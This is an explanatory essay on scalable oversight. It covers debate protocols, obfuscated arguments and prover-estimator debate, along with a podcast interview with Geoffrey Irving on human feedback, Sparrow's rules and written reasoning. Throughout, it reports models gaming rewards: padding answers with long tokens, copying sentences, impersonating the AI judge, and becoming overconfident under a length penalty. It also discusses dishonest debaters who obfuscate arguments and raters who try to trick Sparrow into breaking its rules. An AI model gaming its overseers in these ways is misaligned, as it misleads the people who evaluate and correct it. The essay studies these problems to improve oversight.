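Some true claims have no short quotation to support them, such as Menick and colleagues' example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. They suggested that in a debate, such a claim could be accepted if the opponent failed to find a counterexample.

But the opponent may have missed one. Irving had already worried about this "black swan" problem in 2019. Suppose Alice claims that all swans are white. A single black swan would refute her, but the judge can learn from Bob's failure to produce one only if Bob is good at finding them.

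Making Bob as strong as Alice does not solve the problem. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described debates between people in which a dishonest debater could often make a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the error. They called this an obfuscated argument.

Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. Bob can run a fast test that shows it isn't, but no known algorithm would let him find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice splits the range of possible factors in two and claims that neither half contains one. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one half, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the half he chose again. In the prime-counting game of 2018, Bob always knew which half to challenge, because the theory assumed he had unlimited computing power.

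The judge cannot side with Bob just because he insists there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct proof. Whether or not the proof contains an error, almost every step the judge checks will be fine.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate, since Bob could explain that it is much easier to test whether a number has factors than to find them. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments, because for all of them it seemed possible to construct obfuscated arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play might take too much computation. The new finding was that people could often create such situations on purpose. Barnes and Christiano had no solution, and concluded that debate might be reliable only for arguments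 that were fairly short or could survive a few errors.

### Writing out the whole argument

In November 2023, shortly before Irving left DeepMind, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offered a partial solution. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The debater who proposes an answer must be able to write out the full reasoning for it. The opponent looks for a faulty step, and people judge only a small, fixed number of steps. If an AI drafts a contract, for example, a rater reads the same number of sentences however long the contract is. The proofs also cover judges whose answers vary at random, which the 2018 analogy had left out.

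Alice's trick no longer works, because she would have to write out a check of every possible factor. But the protocols assume that the AI can produce reasoning that people could verify given enough time. They do not help with an answer that rests on intuition learned from many examples, or on an argument too long to write down. In later work with other colleagues, Brown-Cohen and Irving called the requirement a "significant sacrifice". Under these protocols, a programmer must document why every line of code works, rather than defend only the lines that the opponent questions, as in an ordinary debate.

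*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with similar aims that need only one AI and no opponent.

### Estimating where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep debates short by giving Bob an easier task:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
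3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains points if Bob's new probabilities differ from his earlier ones in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, the human verdict replaces Bob's new probabilities.

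Bob can now admit that he does not know where the error is. A product of two different primes has exactly one factor between 1 and its square root. Alice might split that range into ten intervals and claim that none contains the factor. If Bob has no idea where it is, he gives each interval a 90% chance of not containing it. Alice cannot find the factor either, so she will probably pick an interval without it, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that interval into ten and picks again, his estimate will probably be off by about 0.01. Her reward depends on the size of Bob's mistake, so she gains very little.

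However, Bob can now damage a correct argument by assigning slightly low probabilities to many of its parts, so Alice needs an argument that small errors will not overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how sensitive an argument is to such errors. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. For a proof whose 1,000 steps must all be correct, ρ is 1,000, because a 0.1% chance of error in each step could in the worst case guarantee that the proof fails. When Alice has only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects her answer even if it is right, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. An early version of their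 main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the co-authors later corrected it.

In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post that explains the protocol, Barnes praised the theory but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She did not think it solved her original examples. A judge can always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting the honest ones among them. Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at the AI Security Institute, thought the result should change the minds of most people who knew about the problem.

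Barnes's objection seems right about the protocol's usefulness, but the safety result is more than a rule for ignoring arguments, because it shows that Bob can defeat obfuscation with computation comparable to Alice's. Still, nobody knows how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument, but left open how often people can find such evidence or recognise that it is independent.

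The proof also works only if Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. Irving replied to one commenter that if Alice were a stronger or very different model, she might make arguments that Bob could not answer. He told another that systematic human bias could make the whole process unsafe, and gave the example of people using AI for safety research who are too optimistic that new schemes will work.

### What experiments have found

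In the same discussion, Irving said experiments since the original work had been "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments, and that researchers had therefore studied them too little. Barnes wanted well-trained judges and a demanding standard, such as requiring debate to give the correct answer very reliably. She thought experimenters who aim only for a statistically significant improvement need so many examples that each debate has to be cheap and shallow.

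Many of the main results are improvements over a baseline. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an experiment in which members of New York University's debate team argued about a story that the judge had not read. Judges were more accurate and better calibrated than in consultancy, where a single consultant argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that debate also did better in later experiments, including some with AI judges, when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is then a fairly easy baseline to beat, because half of the judges hear only a case for the wrong answer.

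Debate also did well in a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises. For a given difference in strength between the overseer and the AI, debate succeeded most often. But all four succeeded less often as the AI became stronger, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

The choice of judge also matters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people became more accurate after debates, but results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. These mixed results are a problem for any plan to save human time by having models judge most debates. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*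 (2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues proved that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns, and that adversarial debate is not always the best way to learn from a judge.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closer to the use Irving had proposed, because it trains models with debate instead of only testing judges. Alice solves problems, Bob criticises the solutions, and an AI judge provides the reward. Without Bob, Alice learned to impersonate the judge, write in an authoritative tone and declare that problems were flawed, and her accuracy eventually fell. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak, which was about two percentage points higher than without him. The improvement closed roughly 45% of the gap to training with automatically checked answers. The gain is modest, and it was measured on problems whose answers a computer can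 check, whereas obfuscated arguments are most dangerous when answers can't be checked that way.

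## Human feedback and its limits in the interview published in January 2024

Every scheme Irving worked on at DeepMind ends with a human judgement. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *How can AIs know what we want if we don't even know?* (2024), host Spencer Greenberg asked him how far people can trust those judgements. The podcast introduced Irving as a DeepMind researcher. It gave no recording date, but he spoke of his work there in the present tense, so they probably recorded it before he left in December 2023.

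### Longer words

Greenberg asked whether language models already manipulated people. Irving said that it had happened, in innocuous ways, "the very first time we tried it". At OpenAI, his team had trained a model with RLHF and capped the length of its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raters thought long answers sounded smarter, so the model always wrote up to the limit. It also learned to pick tokens with more letters, which made its answers longer without exceeding the cap, and the fancy words impressed the raters too. Once the researchers corrected for this trick, much of the model's apparent performance disappeared.

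Irving did not name the experiment, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019), an OpenAI paper he co-wrote, describes a similar problem with summaries. The researchers trained a model on 60,000 human comparisons, and raters preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time. But the model copied whole sentences from the article 98% of the time, and raters liked its summaries less than those of a baseline that just copied the first three sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. The raters' preferences did make the summaries more truthful, because the model learned to copy. The researchers judged 29 out of 30 summaries accurate, compared with 6 out of 30 before the training.

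Irving concluded that if people supply the reward, much of the work of alignment is designing how they judge. For instance, researchers could warn raters about long words. At DeepMind, his team found that people were better at rating conversations with a chatbot if they also took turns talking to it. He also worried that smarter cheats would be harder to catch, because tests for careless raters rely on most raters either cheating obviously or trying to do a good job. Greenberg, who recruits people for online studies, replied that many cheats already slow down and do the task properly when they suspect a check.

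Better raters would not solve the whole problem, because reward models add errors too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them wordier, vaguer or heavier in jargon, and compared reward models' choices with people's. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. When only one of two answers in the models' training data contained jargon, people had chosen it just 54.4% of the time, so a reward model can evidently turn a slight human preference into a strong one.

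Correcting one bias can also encourage another. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the most common form of reward hacking exploits writing style, especially length. Penalising length is an obvious remedy. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small language model. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. The same training without the penalty had neither effect. OpenAI's model had responded to its cap similarly, by finding another way to win the raters' approval. Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking the newly trained model on several measures at once, since tests on a fixed set of old answers cannot reveal the substitution.

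### An assistant that asks first

Irving wanted developers to favour assistants, which give people information and help, over agents that act on their own. Greenberg objected that the two blur together. An assistant asked how to open a bank account may have to complete the first form before it can see the second. Irving suggested starting from pure information and gradually adding autonomy:

1. The AI lists every action it would take, even loading a web page.
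2. A person looks over the list and approves or rejects each action.
3. A model learns to predict whether a person would approve.
4. When the model is confident of approval, the AI acts without asking.

He thought the first step, where he did most of his own work, was the hardest because people have to be able to trust the information. The last step has a weakness, because the reward models in his research with Adam Gleave could not reliably identify which of their predictions were wrong. An assistant built on similar models might correctly estimate that people would reject one in twenty of its unsupervised actions without being able to identify which ones.

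When Greenberg suggested that the true objective was to support human values, Irving answered, "Actually not that". He hoped that an assistant would need to know much less about values than an agent would, because the person it helps supplies the goal. Greenberg then brought up the Unabomber, who killed people with homemade bombs, and suggested that a good assistant should refuse to help him.

Irving agreed, and said that people other than the user should also judge the assistant. Developers could predict how a neutral group would react to the user's request, and combine that with what the user wants. He conceded that this still requires modelling human values, though fewer of them. A system can recognise that almost everyone objects to bombs without knowing what each person wants from life. The approach works well for bombs but less well when the neutral group is divided. Irving said only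 that developers should mix the two signals "in an appropriate way", which means someone still has to make a value judgement about the mixture.

### A little reflection

People often want something in the moment that they would not want on reflection, such as another hour on social media. Irving wanted AI systems to follow the more considered preference. A rater might write out their reasoning, discuss the answer with the AI, and hear about possible flaws from a second AI. If an AI names the best paper on a psychology topic, a rater cannot read all the others, but a competing AI can look for a better one. If it finds none, that is some evidence for the first answer, subject to the "black swan" problem.

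Reflection did not mean ignoring emotion or intuition, and a person could think for a while and decide that their first reaction was right. Irving preferred to "go a little ways and then stop" rather than continue to what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, the state in which someone's principles and judgements fit together after they have thought everything through. His reason was that people have worse intuitions about conclusions at the end of a long chain of reasoning and find them harder to check. His example was an assistant that asks whether you really want to send a snarky email, a question whose point most people would see at once.

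This is more cautious than his 2019 slides, where the goal was what people would want if they understood all the consequences. But some moral conclusions that most people now accept, such as the wrongness of slavery, once seemed strange to many and took generations of argument to establish. A system that goes only a little beyond its users' first reactions would probably have missed them. Irving would presumably answer that such a system leaves people free to keep arguing, whereas one that follows a long argument to a wrong conclusion may not.

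Greenberg also worried that debate would train AI systems to exploit the human brain, for example by making the judge feel like a bad person for disagreeing. Irving replied that ordinary RLHF already rewards manipulation, since a single answer can play on a rater's emotions with nobody to object. He expected debate to be safer for models of equal ability, because an opponent can point out the manipulation. But he also said that debate is a richer training environment, which may make models more capable. Comparing models of equal ability therefore misses part of the risk, because a model trained by debate might be better at manipulation than the one it replaces.

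### Rules that a few people write and many apply

Greenberg also asked whose culture an AI would absorb. Raters who find eating dogs abhorrent would train it differently from raters who do not. Irving thought people from all cultures should eventually take part in the rating. In the meantime, he wanted a little information from the right people to influence many ratings. Someone from a culture where people eat dogs could write a sentence explaining this, and a rater from elsewhere could judge an answer by that standard without sharing it.

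Written rules can do the same for decisions that take a lot of effort. DeepMind had convened groups resembling citizens' juries, in which selected members of the public discuss an issue in depth, and asked them how AI systems should behave. Irving had encouraged this work but had not done it himself. Holding a session to set the reward for every answer would take too much effort, but a jury could write rules that raters then apply thousands of times.

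DeepMind designed its chatbot Sparrow to follow rules of this kind. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), a paper Irving helped to supervise, lists 23 of them, including bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings. Raters did two main tasks. In one, they chose the best of several replies, some with evidence from a Google search. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to trick Sparrow into breaking it, and then said whether they had succeeded. DeepMind trained one reward model to predict the raters' preferences and another to recognise broken rules, and used both scores to train Sparrow. The best version also picked the highest-scoring of eight candidate replies.

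Raters who tried to make this version break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. Specific rules also made raters' judgements more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.53 when they were asked about specific harms, but 0.37 when they were asked whether the same conversations broke a general rule against harm. The general rule was still useful, because raters who tried to make the model break it found at least 19 conversations with harms that no specific rule covered.

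Sparrow did not improve on every rule. It still gave medical and legal advice under pressure, possibly because it could often find a convincing web page to support it. The researchers drew its rules from earlier work and consulted experts, including a lawyer, rather than having a citizens' jury write them. Irving said that the story "hasn't fully closed yet", so Sparrow is evidence that raters can apply rules, but not that the public can write good ones.

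In constitutional AI, a method associated with Anthropic, a model judges answers against written principles. Irving said people often thought its purpose was to remove humans from the process, but he was more interested in versions where people read the rules too. The rules would then improve human judgement, as instructions do, and raters could notice when a rule makes no sense in a particular case or when the model has misread it. One of Anthropic's published principles, for example, is to choose the response that most encourages "a sense of brotherhood", a phrase that is easy to misread.

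Irving expected rule books to become too long for any rater to read and suggested that machines could select the relevant rules. Glaese and colleagues asked raters to consider at most five rules at a time. But a machine that selects the rules also influences the verdict, so somebody would have to check for rules it left out.

Rules will also conflict. Irving expected people to set priorities and otherwise "muddle through", as courts do. He wanted the AI always to have at least one acceptable option, which was to decline to answer or stop. He admitted that this would be harder to preserve for robots and other systems that act in the world. A surgical robot, for example, cannot safely stop halfway through an operation.

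Training can also weaken the default. Glaese and colleagues tested Sparrow with ambiguous questions about people from different groups, where the right reply was "I don't know". Reinforcement learning made the model less likely to give that reply and more likely to answer with a stereotype. Its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is even-handed and 1 is always stereotyped.

### Adding up evidence

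Nobody could have found that increase by reading one conversation. Irving gave the example of a poem whose main character is called Susan. The name is fine, but a rater who sees only this poem cannot know whether the model calls every character Susan. Showing the rater all the names would be too much information, and a summary requires someone to decide which patterns matter.

He worried more about supervising statistical reasoning, because he thought machines might become very good at it before they were good at other things. In most real arguments, each piece of evidence makes the conclusion a little more or less likely, whereas each step in a mathematical proof is either valid or not. People are bad at combining such evidence. For example, they commit the conjunction fallacy, judging that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Irving thought that raters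 would by default teach such mistakes to the AI, and that experts make them too.

His 2019 slides had already asked how debate could handle a simple statistic, the average height of a human. If a judge can check only the heights of particular people, Alice has to divide the world's population in half again and again, which takes about 33 rounds for seven billion people. Irving proposed a quicker game that uses chance. Alice claims that the average is 1.6 m, someone picks a person at random, and Alice loses the square of her error. If the person is 1.5 m tall, she loses (1.6 − 1.5)² = 0.01. Over many random picks,

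average loss = (claim − mean)² + variance of heights.

Alice cannot change the variance, so her best claim is the true mean. One measurement is enough to give her the right incentive, although the judge could not determine the mean from it.

Irving had no such solution for a claim like "it's going to rain tomorrow because it feels like rain". The feeling comes from many past days, and no single day can settle whether the claim is right. He considered letting Alice cite a model trained on those days and letting Bob dispute any of the data, but this would take an impractical amount of computing and require the judge to trust the model.

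Overlapping evidence illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a drug has an even chance of working, and a favourable trial is three times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. Two independent favourable trials raise the odds that it works to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second report only describes the first trial's patients again, the odds stay at 3 to 1, or 75%. With ten favourable reports, the odds could be 59,049 to 1 if all are independent, or still 3 to 1 if all describe the same patients. The judge needs to know how the reports are related, and checking a random report doesn't reveal this because each is worth 3 to 1 by itself.

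Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger had examined this problem in "Learning the smooth prior", a post published on 29 April 2022. It concerned Paul Christiano's proposal to have an AI learn a large body of background knowledge that people could use to make predictions. People would have to judge how likely it was that all of this knowledge was true, while reading only a few statements at a time. If it contained 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 0.004%, but if every statement repeated the same fact in different words, the chance would be 99%.

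Real knowledge lies somewhere between, and it does not divide neatly into separate facts. In Irving's example, a series of statements changes by small steps from a description of huskies to the claim that ripe tomatoes are usually red. Each statement is closely related to its neighbours, but the first is unrelated to the last, and there is no obvious place to divide the series.

Irving speculated that people might work out the probability of a whole set of statements from their judgements about small groups of them. This cannot work in general, and a fair four-sided die provides a counterexample.

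| Three claims about one roll | Chance of each | Chance of each pair | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A judge who checked every claim and every pair would get the same numbers in both rows, even though the claims in the first row cannot all be true. Similar examples exist for groups of any size. The remaining hope is that such cases are rare in practice, or that a debater can always expose them with a short argument.

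In a July 2022 comment on another researcher's explanation of the post, Irving described two ways to stay safe. Either the probabilities people can work out are close enough to the model's for safety margins to cover the difference, or something like ELK works and developers can restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people understand. The first requires people to measure that difference without being able to see the model's probabilities. The second might make the model much less useful, because it would have to ignore patterns it could not explain.

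In the interview, Irving suggested a partial remedy, which was to reward the machine for pointing out the sketchiest part of an argument so that the rater could spend nearly all their time on it. This would help if two trial reports covered the same patients, because an opponent could point to the pair. It would help less if hundreds of reports overlapped slightly, since no part of the argument would look especially sketchy.

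### Guessing first

Many developers hope to supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Greenberg asked how anyone could know that the answer came from that reasoning. "It gets worse", Irving replied, because people should not even want the answer to come from it. He gave the example of mathematicians, who guess that something is true and then look for a proof, which gives them a reason to keep the guess.

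Greenberg suggested that people then examine the thoughts that led to the guess. Irving said that those thoughts are fast, messy and mostly not in words, and he expected the same of machines. He thought a machine that reasoned only in language would be far less capable, and so irrelevant to aligning the best models. He wanted guessing and checking to resemble a very fast version of careful thought, but he had no theory of what that meant and said his team was working on one.

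The example of the mathematician suggests a partial answer, that a justification found afterwards is still useful if the model would have dropped its answer without one. This works in mathematics because false claims have no valid proofs, but it works badly where someone can find respectable support for almost anything, as Sparrow could for medical advice. The value of written reasoning therefore depends on how hard it is to justify a wrong answer. Debate rests on a similar claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

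Researchers could test this by changing or removing a step in the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does not, the step neither caused the answer nor checked it. The 2026 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues is only indirect evidence, because it measured expressed confidence and not reasoning. Still, the model expressed more confidence after training even though it was right less often, which is a reason for caution about what models write about their own answers.
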